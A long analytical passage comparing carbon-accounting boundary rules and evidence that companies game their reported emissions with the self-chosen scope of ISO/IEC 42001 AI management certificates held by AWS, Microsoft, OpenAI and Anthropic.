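The chain emits 105 tonnes, and each company correctly reports 105, so adding up the four reports gives 420. Adding up only the Scope 1 column gives the correct total, because only one company directly emits each tonne. But this works only if companies draw their boundaries consistently, as the joint venture showed. Because of the double counting, GHG Protocol warns against adding up companies' Scope 3 emissions to find the total for a region. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), a working group member makes a similar point about company inventories and national ones.

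Reductions are also counted more than once. If the power station captured half of its emissions, actual emissions would fall by 50 tonnes, but each of the four companies could report a 50-tonne reduction. A government that taxed each company on its full total would tax the same emissions four times.

Double counting matters much less when the purpose is to show what each company could change. GHG Protocol gives the example of an electrical appliance. The power company can burn less carbon, the owner can use the appliance more efficiently, the manufacturer can design a better one, and the retailer can stock it. All four can affect the same tonne of emissions, so dividing it into quarters would avoid double counting but understate what each could prevent. However, the figures don't show how to divide the blame or the cost.

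### How much companies left out

In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021), Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll examined the 2019 emissions of 56 large technology companies. Some companies gave one figure in their own reports and another to CDP, some counted only part of a category, and some skipped whole categories. After correcting for these faults, Klaaßen and Stoll found that the companies' reports had omitted about half of their total emissions, or roughly 390 million tonnes.

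The missing half is an estimate because the companies never published those figures. The sample also covers one industry, and companies that make phones or software may have different gaps from companies that make cement. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the omissions to be minor.

GHG Protocol wrote in its March 2026 update that companies may have left out Scope 3 categories as insignificant or beyond their influence, even when those emissions were part of their business models. Under the 2011 standard, a company could give either reason without first estimating the emissions it left out. Respondents to GHG Protocol's survey and members of its working group complained that this approach was subjective and could hide significant sources.

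### The draft limits on exclusions

The planned revision, which is not yet in force, would replace these judgements with percentages. According to GHG Protocol's December 2025 update, a company would have to report Scope 3 and could leave out at most 1% of its Scope 1 emissions, 1% of its Scope 2 emissions and 5% of its required Scope 3 emissions (those inside the minimum boundaries). Another working group was still reviewing the 1% limit for Scope 2.

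The company would have to estimate all its required emissions every year to show that it was within the limits. It could choose which sources to leave out, as long as it disclosed and justified the exclusions. The Scope 3 working group considered thresholds from 80% to 100% before settling on 95%, which 87% of its members supported. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, already sets the same 5% limit on exclusions, and CDP uses it as a rule of thumb.

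The 2004 standard had advised against any such threshold because a permitted omission can lead to underestimates, and because a company has to estimate the omitted emissions anyway to prove that they are small enough. During the revision, several people asked why a company that has estimated everything shouldn't report everything. The GHG Protocol replied that without a threshold, an auditor could fail a company over any unreported source, however small. It also said that companies may not want to publish poor estimates of small sources.

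The reply works well for an office's stationery but less well for a very large value chain. Suppose a company's emissions are 100,000 tonnes in Scope 1, 50,000 in Scope 2 and 10 million in required Scope 3.

| | Emissions (tonnes) | Limit | Permitted omission (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Scope 2 | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Required Scope 3 | 10,000,000 | 5% | 500,000 |
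| **Total** | **10,150,000** | | **501,500** |

The company may omit Scope 3 emissions more than three times as large as its Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. It must report a boiler that emits 1,001 tonnes, but it may leave out a supplier whose share of the emissions is 400 times larger. The GHG Protocol justifies the stricter limits for Scopes 1 and 2 by noting that companies have better data there. That is sensible, but it makes the rule strictest where this company's emissions are smallest.

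A single limit for all three scopes would be worse. The working group on the main standard considered one and chose separate limits instead. A combined limit of 1% would let this company omit 101,500 tonnes, enough to leave out all of its Scope 1 emissions.

The 5% limit does stop a company from dropping its largest category and advertising that it has reported 14 of 15. The limit is a share of emissions, not of categories, so a company can't meet it by reporting many small categories. The company with ten AI systems could use that tactic by certifying its simple tools.

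But the total would not include optional emissions, or certain types of investment that a company has excluded. It would also leave out any downstream emissions the company has excluded for intermediate products, such as a plastic resin that other manufacturers turn into thousands of different things. GHG Protocol explains that estimates for such products are very uncertain. For a company that mainly sells intermediate products, this exemption could matter more than the 5%.

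### Weak data, little influence and small firms

Much Scope 3 data is rough. BASF, for instance, found emission factors (average emissions per kilogram) for about 90% of the products it bought, by weight, and extrapolated to the rest. A 20% error in the example's 10 million tonnes would be 2 million tonnes, four times the permitted omission. In October 2025, the board that approves the standard polled its members on the limits for Scopes 1 and 2. Nine supported the limits and two opposed them. The concerns GHG Protocol recorded included the accuracy of "hotspot analysis", the quick estimate that companies could use to work out their exclusions, and this concern applies even more to Scope 3.

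The working groups propose to label weak data instead of leaving it out. Companies would have to split their Scope 3 figures by the type of data behind them, and 80% of the members who voted supported this. However, one option under discussion is an "unclassified" label for companies that cannot or will not make the split.

Labels also don't solve the problem of estimates that determine what a company may omit. Under the draft, a company *should* use the best available data for this purpose, but it *may* use any method. Suppose industry averages put one supplier's emissions at 400,000 tonnes, or 4% of a 10-million-tonne total, while the supplier's own records would give 900,000, or 8.6% of the corrected total. The company could use the industry average and exclude the supplier, even if it had the records. An auditor might object under the standard's general principle of accuracy, but a requirement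 to use the better data would be much easier to enforce.

Other critics say that companies have little influence over their suppliers and customers. This is sometimes true, as when a small company buys from a big steelmaker, but a large buyer can have a lot of influence. Abengoa, a Spanish engineering company, required all its suppliers to set up emissions reporting for what it bought, and to provide either verified figures or the data behind them.

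GHG Protocol's main reply is that reporting an emission doesn't commit a company to reducing it. A company may concentrate on the categories where it has most influence and rely on cleaner electricity grids and similar changes to reduce the rest. Although influence is a good guide to where a company should act, a lack of it is a poor reason to leave an emission out of the accounts. The coal mine can't make the power station more efficient, but an investor who never saw the 100 tonnes would badly misunderstand the mine's business.

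The burden on small firms is the most persuasive objection, because a firm with 20 employees may have hundreds of suppliers and no staff to collect data from them. The working group on the main standard proposed letting small and medium-sized companies report only their three most relevant categories, unless a law already requires them to disclose climate information. GHG Protocol conceded that this would produce only a partial inventory. It would also give the firm back some choice over what to count, since somebody has to decide which three categories are most relevant. As of December 2025, the board had not considered the proposal and was still discussing whether the GHG Protocol should set different levels of reporting or leave that to the regulators and programmes that use its standards.

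## Evidence that companies game their carbon boundaries

A company can lower its reported emissions without emitting any less. It can choose a consolidation rule that excludes a high-emitting site, sell the site, or pay a supplier to do the high-emitting work. It can also keep the same boundary and calculate its emissions with more favourable figures. An investor who reads only the total can't distinguish these methods from each other or from a real cut. Several groups of researchers have tried to, mostly by comparing what companies report with some other measure of what they do.

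### What companies reported after climate scandals

In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) looked for manipulation just after emissions scandals, when companies have a strong motive for it. Their sample covers 896 public companies between 2012 and 2021, or 5,370 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), and 480 climate controversies. They took the controversies from RepRisk, which tracks reports of corporate misconduct, and kept only severe, widely covered incidents about air pollution that involved a particular company. *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*, an article from the Foster School of Business, where Sampson and Shi work, gives leaked documents about emissions plans as one example.

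To detect underreporting, the researchers used a model to predict each company's direct emissions (its Scope 1) from observable features of its production, since engineering research shows that emissions depend on output and technology. They measured underreporting as the gap between the prediction and the published figure. For example, if the model predicts 500,000 tonnes for a steelmaker that reports 450,000, the gap is 50,000 tonnes.

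The researchers then tracked this gap from year to year and compared companies that had a controversy with companies that had none. They found little sign of underreporting before a controversy. In the four years after one, companies were more likely to underreport, and they underreported by larger amounts. The researchers do not give the size of this change in their summary.

A model of this kind can be wrong about any one company. A steelmaker with an unusually efficient furnace that the model doesn't account for will look like an underreporter every year. But a constant error can't explain a gap that widens after a scandal. A more serious objection is that the scandal may have shamed the company into cutting its emissions in ways the model missed, in which case the lower reported figure was accurate.

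Gipper and colleagues tested whether the gap reflected real emissions cuts by looking at which companies had it. The gap was concentrated among companies that took no costly action such as selling polluting assets, investing in cleaner technology or developing green patents. If it reflected real cuts, it should have been largest among the companies that did most. Shi told the Foster School of Business that companies overall did not systematically change such actions after a controversy. The few that did act did not underreport their emissions.

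The researchers found no underreporting of emissions after less prominent climate incidents, or after comparable controversies about social issues or environmental harm unrelated to carbon. The largest declines in reported emissions followed severe climate incidents that national and international newspapers covered.

Intent explains the overall pattern better than carelessness does. Poor record-keeping is common in this field, and Cohen and Rouen (2025) examined 900 emissions disclosures from 276 of the largest American companies and concluded that such disclosures are unreliable. But carelessness alone would produce errors before a scandal as well as after it, and it would not explain why the figures turn low just when the press starts paying attention. Intent is still an inference about the companies as a group, and it would be unsafe to apply it to any one of them. A company might fix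 gas leaks or switch fuels after a scandal, which could lower its emissions without showing up as a patent or a large investment.

### Boundaries or calculation factors

The study doesn't separate boundary choices from other ways of lowering a Scope 1 figure. Managers who want a lower figure can redefine which operations count as the company's own, but they can also change the data or the emission factors they use. There are some clues about which methods they used in the companies that underreported most.

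Underreporting was strongest in companies with complicated networks of subsidiaries and in those with large non-controlling interests, which are the stakes that outside investors hold in a group's subsidiaries. Where outside investors hold such stakes, the parent can report lower emissions by choosing the equity share rule, which leaves out their portion of a subsidiary's emissions, over financial control, which includes it. A company with a complicated network can simply leave a subsidiary out of its inventory, because outsiders who don't know how many subsidiaries it has won't notice.

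We would expect both findings if companies were using their boundaries to lower the total. But Gipper and colleagues also found more underreporting in companies that relied on estimated emissions instead of measured ones, which suggests that some of the shortfall came from the calculations. The model may also fit complicated groups less well than simple ones. If it predicts emissions from the whole group's output and the company reports by equity share, a gap will appear even if nobody has cheated. That gap should also exist before the scandal, so it can't easily explain the change afterwards.

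*Emissions gaming?*, a pilot study at King's Business School in London by Aikman, Dong and colleagues, published in June 2023, measured how much the choice of calculation method alone can change a company's emissions total. The researchers used activity data from three companies to calculate the largest and smallest totals that the GHG Protocol permits. The basic calculation multiplies an activity, such as litres of diesel burned, by an emission factor. A further multiplier converts methane and other gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

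On average across the three companies, the largest estimate was between 4.6 and 6.7 times the smallest. A business that could justify reporting 10,000 tonnes could therefore justify roughly 46,000 to 67,000 from the same activities. Part of the spread comes from the choice of database, since the British government's emission factors are on average 10% lower than the American government's. A 10% difference is too small to explain a fivefold range, so most of the spread presumably comes from the choice of method and from individual factors that differ by much more than the average. For instance, a company can estimate the emissions from the steel it buys by weight or by price. If it paid a premium for the steel, the estimate based on price is higher.

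The King's pilot does not measure boundary choice, because the activities stayed the same in every calculation. It also shows only what companies could do. The GHG Protocol ranks the methods by accuracy and treats the crudest as a fallback, so a company with good records would have to ignore that advice to reach some of these totals. Some incentives also favour a high figure. Aikman and colleagues point out that a consultant who also sells carbon offsets earns more if the client's emissions look high. Still, the range is so wide that a suspiciously low total is not, by itself, evidence that anyone moved a boundary.

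### Restating past emissions after mergers and sales

Gipper and colleagues also studied how companies revise their old figures, and this work provides the clearest evidence about boundaries. A company's reported emissions rise when it buys another business and fall when it sells one, although neither deal changes what goes into the atmosphere. The GHG Protocol therefore requires companies to restate earlier years after such deals, as if the new boundary had applied all along.

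Suppose a company emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in an earlier year and then buys or sells a business that emits 300,000 tonnes a year. Nothing else changes.

| Deal | Emissions now (tonnes) | Earlier year, restated (tonnes) | Trend if restated | Trend if not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the business | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 | No change | Up 30% |
| Sells the business | 700,000 | 700,000 | No change | Down 30% |

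An honest company restates its old emissions figure after both the purchase and the sale, and reports no change. A company that wants a flattering trend restates after the purchase, to remove the 30% rise, but not after the sale, to keep the 30% fall. If it bought the business and later sold it, it could report a fall from 1,300,000 tonnes to 1,000,000, or 23%, even though its emissions were the same as before the purchase.

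Gipper and his co-authors found that a company was more likely to restate its past emissions in years when it made an acquisition and less likely to in years when it made a divestiture. Because they compared each company with itself over time, differences in diligence between companies can't explain the result. The result is also based on the companies' own published revisions, so it is less vulnerable to errors in a model of expected emissions.

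The size of the deals may be an innocent explanation. If companies tend to buy whole businesses and sell single plants, many of the sales may have seemed too small to be worth a restatement. Effort is a less convincing explanation, since a seller already has the plant's past emissions data and only has to subtract them, whereas a buyer has to get them from someone else.

### Why hiring a verifier did not stop it

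Companies became more likely to pay for third-party assurance of their emissions after a controversy. Gipper and colleagues found that this assurance did not reduce later underreporting unless the board also exercised oversight.

Foster School of Business attributes this to a conflict of interest, since the managers under pressure to report a lower number often hire the verifier. Even an independent verifier may have nothing to object to if managers choose a permitted boundary and permitted emission factors that give a low total. Directors, however, can ask why the method changed in the year of the scandal and make the managers answer. The article recommends that boards, not managers, hire the verifier.

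The finding about boards may not reflect an effect of oversight, because companies whose directors take an interest in climate reporting may already be less inclined to manipulate it. Settling the question would require studying companies that were forced to add board oversight.

Other research is more favourable to assurance. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024), in *Carbon Accounting Quality*, found that assurance is associated with better carbon accounting, partly because assurers identify faults in a company's systems and so reduce omissions. When three EU countries made assurance of non-financial reports compulsory, companies there did better carbon accounting than they had before. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with assurance report a carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business)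 9.5% higher than their peers', and later reduce it by 3.3%. The higher figure may mean that assured companies leave less out, but it would also appear if more carbon-intensive companies were more likely to seek assurance.

These results can all be true. A company may learn where its records are faulty if it has to buy assurance or buys it in a quiet year, but a company that buys it during a scandal may mainly want the assurer's name on the report. The evidence from the three countries is the most useful for designing a rule, because companies there did not choose whether to have their figures checked.

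### Oil and gas fields that companies own but don't operate

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, studied eight large oil and gas companies in a 2018 report, which it described in the press release *Joint Ventures Mask Global Oil & Gas Emissions Risk*. EDF estimated that fields the companies partly owned but did not operate produced a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Most of the companies' pledges to cut methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, left these fields out, and only BP and ExxonMobil reported methane from everything they owned.

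BP operated fields that produced the equivalent of 1.3 billion barrels of oil in 2017, but was a partner in assets that produced more than 5.5 billion. The comparison exaggerates what BP might be leaving out, because the larger figure includes the shares of all its partners.

*Joint Action*, a later EDF report by Douglas, avoided this problem by counting only each company's own share. It used 2021 production data from the seven largest publicly traded oil companies, including BP, Shell and ExxonMobil. On average, half of their production came from joint ventures they did not operate. Their methane targets covered 11% of world oil and gas production, and would have covered 30% if the companies had extended them to all their joint ventures. If their operating partners had adopted similar targets across their own businesses, the figure would have been 45%.

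About 60% of the non-operated production was in partnership with national oil companies, which face much less shareholder pressure to disclose. Nearly three-quarters was in regions with weak regulation. When partners create a new company to run a field, none of them is the operator, so the field can fall outside every partner's targets, much as Nallo fell outside Holland Industries' boundary.

These figures measure production and the coverage of targets, not how many tonnes of emissions are missing, and they are poor evidence of motive. Oil companies form joint ventures to share costs and risks, and the law often requires them to in countries where a national oil company dominates. The 50% figure also doesn't show that operational control gives a company a smaller total. Under that rule, a company leaves out its share of the fields it doesn't run but counts its partners' shares of the fields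 it does run.

Suppose a company's share of production is 100 million barrels, half from fields it operates and half from fields it doesn't, and that every barrel causes the same emissions. Equity share always covers 100 million barrels. Operational control covers all the production from the fields the company operates, so the total depends on how much of those fields it owns.

| Average stake in the fields it operates | Barrels covered by operational control | Barrels covered by equity share |
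|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5 million | 100 million |
| 50% | 100 million | 100 million |
| 40% | 125 million | 100 million |

A company with small stakes in the fields it operates reports more emissions under operational control, which fits the EPA's remark that this rule often includes the most assets. Showing that a company picked its rule to look cleaner would require its emissions under each rule and, ideally, some sign that it compared them before choosing.

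The Daily Climate's *Oil and gas firms hide climate impacts in investments* reports a study by Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, which found that emissions from investments would add 24% to the footprint of the 20 largest oil and gas companies. That is a large omission from the companies' reports, but the estimate does not show why they left those emissions out.

### Selling polluting plants

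A company can also move pollution outside its boundary by selling the plant that produces it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They matched the sales to the Toxic Release Inventory, the EPA's register of the toxic chemicals that individual plants release. Their evidence is therefore about toxic pollution and only indirectly about greenhouse gases. But because the register tracks each plant regardless of who owns it, they could see a plant's pollution both before and after it left the seller's boundary.

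They first looked at how companies respond to environmental pressure, which they measured with an index that included coverage by ratings agencies, pension fund shareholdings, local politics and past environmental incidents. When pressure rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), companies were 54% more likely than usual to sell a polluting plant, but only 9% to 31% more likely to close one or try to reduce its pollution.

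The buyers were under less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to be covered by an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating agency. Many already had, or set up, a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller. Xu explained in *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), an article from her university, that a company that sells a plant still needs what the plant makes, so it looks for a friendly buyer who will keep supplying it.

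After a sale, a plant's pollution and its efforts to reduce it changed no more or less than at plants that had not been sold. Duchin and colleagues recognized that this comparison could miss reductions elsewhere, because sellers might keep the plants they could clean up and sell those they couldn't, or buyers might cut pollution at their other sites. So they added up pollution at all the sellers' and buyers' plants, and found that the combined total had not fallen either.

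The sellers' environmental ratings nevertheless rose by 160% on average, and their overall ESG ratings by 103%. The likelihood that the EPA would take enforcement action against them fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 7%. Some of that drop is automatic, because a company can't break the rules at a plant it no longer owns. The higher ratings are harder to defend, because they reflect a change in ownership, while the plants pollute as much as before and may still supply the seller.

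Companies sell plants for ordinary reasons, such as raising cash or leaving an unprofitable line of business, and these probably explain many of the 888 sales. The researchers reply that most of their results appeared only for polluting plants, not clean ones. Sellers were also much more likely to promote their environmental policies in calls with investors after such a sale. This is good evidence that environmental pressure caused some of the sales, but it doesn't show which ones. Xu calls the practice a "cosmetic" redrawing of the firm's boundary and says it is perfectly legal.

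Her work also complicates the scandal study, in which Gipper and colleagues counted the sale of polluting assets as one of the real, costly responses that set sincere companies apart from manipulators. If such sales usually leave total pollution unchanged, some of the companies that seemed sincere had moved their pollution instead of misreporting it, and the researchers counted too many companies as honest.

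Carbon accounting has two defences against a sale of this kind, and both are weak at present. If the seller goes on buying the plant's output, the emissions should reappear in its Scope 3 as purchased goods, but reporting Scope 3 is optional under the 2004 standard. If the seller restates its emissions for earlier years, the apparent cut disappears, but sales are the deals after which companies tend not to restate.

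### Buying from foreign suppliers

Outsourcing has the same effect as a sale but doesn't require a buyer. A manufacturer that stops making a part and imports it instead moves the emissions from its own Scope 1 to a supplier's. *Outsourcing Climate Change* (Dai, Duan and colleagues, 2021) examines this in American companies, using emissions data and records of individual import transactions. When a company's imports rose, its own emissions fell and its suppliers' emissions rose.

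A company's emissions and its suppliers' usually rise and fall together, because both depend on how much the company sells. In slides on the work, Dai and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's Scope 1 emissions went with a 4.9% increase in its Scope 3 emissions. A one-standard-deviation increase in imports weakened that link by 2.4%, which is consistent with some companies replacing their own production with that of other companies.

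The slides also raise the objection that American companies may choose where to import from based on cost rather than carbon. Moving production abroad for cheaper labour would lower a company's own emissions and raise its suppliers', just as a plan to look greener would. In a later version of the abstract, Dai and colleagues write that offshoring, differences in regulation and supply chain disruption don't fully explain the pattern. They attribute a significant part of it to agency problems, meaning managers who serve their own interests at the shareholders' expense. Outsourcing emissions improved short-term profits but lowered the company's value and raised its cost of capital, a trade-off that a manager might accept if their bonus depended on this year's results.

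This is evidence that emissions move across the boundary, but it doesn't establish how total world emissions changed. If foreign suppliers burn more coal than the American factories they replace, the total goes up. Figures for suppliers are also less certain than those for the companies themselves. When suppliers publish nothing, analysts often have to estimate their emissions from what their customers spend, so any increase in imports raises the estimate whether or not the suppliers pollute more.

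Better evidence that the boundary itself affects these decisions comes from a case where it seemed likely to widen. In March 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for comments on climate disclosure, which gave companies new reason to think they might have to report Scope 3. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (2025) compares companies that such a rule would affect with companies it would not. The affected companies reduced their imports relative to the others, and there is some evidence that they made more of their products in-house and improved their environmental efforts.

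If companies outsourced only to save on labour, a request for comments on disclosure should not have reduced their outsourcing. But they may not have been hiding anything. The reduction was concentrated among companies for which Scope 3 reporting would probably cost most, and a company might drop a foreign supplier simply to avoid having to collect the supplier's fuel bills.

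## What ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover at large AI companies

A company seeking a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, can choose which systems and departments to include. Emissions reporting gives companies less freedom, because they must choose one of three boundary rules and apply it across the group. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all advertise that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, but their certificates differ in scope.

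ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a paper that compares the standard with American and European rules, points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves unacceptable risk to be defined by context, contracts or the law. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses its risks, makes someone responsible for them and reviews the results. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two certified companies can tolerate very different risks.

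### How a company sets its scope

The company first determines which of the standard's roles it has. These include AI producers, which design and develop AI systems; AI providers, which supply products or services based on them; and AI customers, which use them. A large developer usually has all three roles, because it builds a model, sells access to it and uses AI in its own offices.

Clause 4.3 requires the company to determine the boundaries of its management system. The company must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and put the scope in writing. The clause doesn't require any particular kind of system to be included. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?*, a guide from the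 British certifier BSI, adds that a company must identify the AI systems, datasets and pipelines involved and can't simply reuse the scope of its information security certificate.

Next, the company assesses the risks of the systems in scope and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, covering topics such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The company records its choices in a statement of applicability, which must give a reason for including or omitting each control. For instance, a company could omit the control on suppliers on the grounds that it buys no AI.

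The statement of applicability covers only controls inside the boundary. Suppose the invented company with ten AI systems certifies three of its simple tools. It has to account for all 38 controls, but only for those tools. The autonomous agent that carries more than half of the company's expected harm is outside the management system, so the company can get the certificate without even assessing the agent's risks. Under the GHG Protocol's draft, by contrast, a company would have to estimate the emissions it leaves out.

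An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents, including the scope and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they check whether its staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a fuller recertification audit before it expires.

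AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, passed an audit in March 2026, also with no findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* called this a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* called it a surveillance audit, which need not re-examine the whole management system. The timing supports Collab365, because Microsoft had held the certificate for only a year.

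### What certifiers have to check and print

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published rules for certifiers of AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. The standard adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which already requires certificates to state the activities, products and services in their scope.

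ISO/IEC 42006 adds two items to the certificate. The first is the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. A reader can use it to tell whether the company has changed its controls since the audit, but needs the statement itself to see which controls the company left out. The second is a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may advertise that its management system is certified, but it would need certification under a separate product scheme to put a certification mark on its chatbot.

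The scope also determines who can do the audit. The audit team must collectively understand the technical fields and applications in the scope, so a company that adds a medical imaging system to a scope full of chatbots needs auditors who know computer vision and healthcare. The rule is sensible, but it probably makes a wide scope more expensive, which gives the company another reason to keep the scope narrow.

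Some of the rules limit what a client can hide from the certifier. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. This guards against a company including a system in the scope and then refusing to let the certifier examine it, but it doesn't apply to systems the company never included.

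Other rules address conflicts of interest, although the client still pays the certifier. A certifier may meet a client beforehand to determine the scope and check whether the client is ready. It may not consult for the client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name.

AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft announced their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so their certifiers at first worked under the general standard, which lacks the extra wording about labels.

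### What four companies have certified

The four companies describe their scopes in quite different ways.

| Company | Scope in its public statements | Where to find the certificate or more detail |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Four named services, as announced in November 2024 | AWS Artifact, inside the customer console |
| Microsoft, for 365 Copilot | Two AI systems in 2025 and three by 2026 | Service Trust Portal |
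| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models, in two named roles | OpenAI trust portal |
| Anthropic | No list of products | Trust Center, with copies on request |

AWS's certification is the easiest to check. It covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, including other companies' models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS keeps a separate list of certified services, so the number may have changed since. On its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page, AWS refers readers to the certificate rather than naming the services, but warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association" when they build on AWS.

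Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certification covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in March 2025. By March 2026 Microsoft had added Copilot Studio, a tool customers use to build their own AI agents, bringing the number of AI systems covered to three, according to Help Net Security. In April 2026, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* still listed only the original two. Microsoft may not have updated the page, but a customer who relied on it would have been wrong about the certification's scope.

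Besides those three systems, Microsoft has announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives developers access to AI models. In May 2026 the Polish technology site CentrumXP counted eight certified Microsoft products, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors. None of these sources gives the total number of AI systems at Microsoft, so readers can't tell what share the eight represent.

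OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page defines the scope of its management system by role as well as by product. The system covers OpenAI's consumer and business products and models "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". This scope is broader than that of its main information security certificate, which covers the OpenAI API (the service through which other software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The inclusion of consumer products suggests that OpenAI does not always seek the smallest possible scope.

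Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year without naming any products. Its help page on certifications lists ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic writes there that the article is about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, with a separate page for consumer products. The certificate could still cover the consumer versions of Claude, since Anthropic is only directing customers to the right help page. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't settle the question, because it includes a date and a description of the standard but no scope statement.

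### What the public wording leaves unknown

The largest gap in the four companies' public descriptions is that none states whether the certificate covers internal use, such as staff writing code or doing research with the company's own models.

OpenAI's wording comes closest to an answer, but it is ambiguous. If an OpenAI engineer uses an unreleased model to rewrite part of the company's software, OpenAI is both the model's producer and its user. Producer is one of the two roles in the statement, but user is not, so the scope may include OpenAI's rules for developing and testing the model but exclude its rules for what the engineer may let the model do. It is also unclear whether "models" includes those that OpenAI has not yet put into a product. Only the full certificate or OpenAI itself could settle these questions.

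Help Net Security reported that Microsoft uses AI agents to help its engineers assess the risks of new AI features, with human reviewers making the final decisions. Auditors who examine how Microsoft assesses risk might well come across these agents. But the systems Microsoft names in its ISO/IEC 42001 scope are customer products, so a reader can't tell whether the agents themselves must meet the standard.

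ISO/IEC 42001 certificates often appear to exclude a company's internal use of AI. BDO, an accounting firm that advises companies on certification, writes in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that only a subset of organisations include internal use, where their stakeholders require it. It adds that formal certification is less common for AI that a company uses only internally. This evidence makes it more likely that any given certificate omits internal use, but it is too weak to show that those held by AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic do.

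Microsoft's certificate doesn't cover customers' use of Copilot. Microsoft explains that a customer that wants its own certificate can draw on Microsoft's, but must hire an assessor to examine its own organisation and Copilot setup. One practical reason, according to Collab365, is that an employee's assistant can draw on old documents the company forgot to restrict, and Microsoft's certificate doesn't cover a customer's file permissions.

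### The case for letting companies choose

Supporters of self-defined scope argue that it lets one standard fit every kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for both a hospital that buys a single diagnostic tool and a developer with hundreds of millions of users. A scope rule that suited both would be hard to write, because a list of compulsory systems would either burden the hospital with irrelevant work or miss most of what the developer does.

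They also argue that a company can start small and widen its scope. BDO describes some companies that include all their AI services from the beginning, and others that start with a core set and add products or business units later. If the standard required everything at once, some of the second group would presumably not apply, and customers would have no outside check on any of those companies' systems. Microsoft took the gradual approach, going from Copilot and Copilot Chat to eight certified products in little more than a year.

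The third argument is that buyers need not be misled, because the certificate states its scope and they can check whether it includes a product. Auditors also provide some check on the scope before buyers see it. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Scope*, a guide from an audit firm, warns clients that auditors will question a scope that appears to leave out significant AI systems without credible reasoning.

The first two arguments are good reasons not to demand full coverage from every applicant, but they are less persuasive for a company that could afford full coverage and has held a certificate for years. The argument for starting small doesn't require a company to widen its scope later, and the company gets the same badge whether or not it does. A certifier could ask for a dated plan for covering the remaining systems, which would make a promise to expand easier to check.

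CertPro's point is harder to weigh because an auditor who questions a narrow scope can make a company reconsider it, but "credible reasoning" is a loose test. According to BDO, companies include the AI services most relevant to their stakeholders. A software company could reasonably tell the auditor that its customers care about the products they buy, and leave out the system it uses to screen job applicants. The applicants are affected by that system, but they aren't customers and are unlikely to be consulted.

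### Announcements and access to certificates

Printing the scope on the certificate informs only people who see the certificate. Most people will see the company's announcement instead, and companies tend to describe the certification more broadly than an audit of procedures would justify.

Anthropic hoped that its certificate would give the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The auditors' task was to check that Anthropic had procedures for testing and followed them. Readers could think that the auditors had tested Claude, because Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its framework. Similarly, AWS tells customers that an outside body has validated that AWS is "taking proactive steps" to manage the risks of AI, but customers have to read further to learn that the validation covers a specified set of services.

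Microsoft has described its certification with varying care. In its announcement for 365 Copilot, Microsoft said that an independent party had validated its "application of the necessary framework and capabilities" to manage risks, which is close to what the auditors did. But it described Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot as products that "prioritize responsible innovation and are validated by an independent third party". This presents a finding about Microsoft's procedures as a finding about its products, a confusion that the notice about labels in ISO/IEC 42006 should help to prevent. Certifiers can encourage this kind of language. BSI, for example, tells potential clients that certification demonstrates "leadership in responsible AI".

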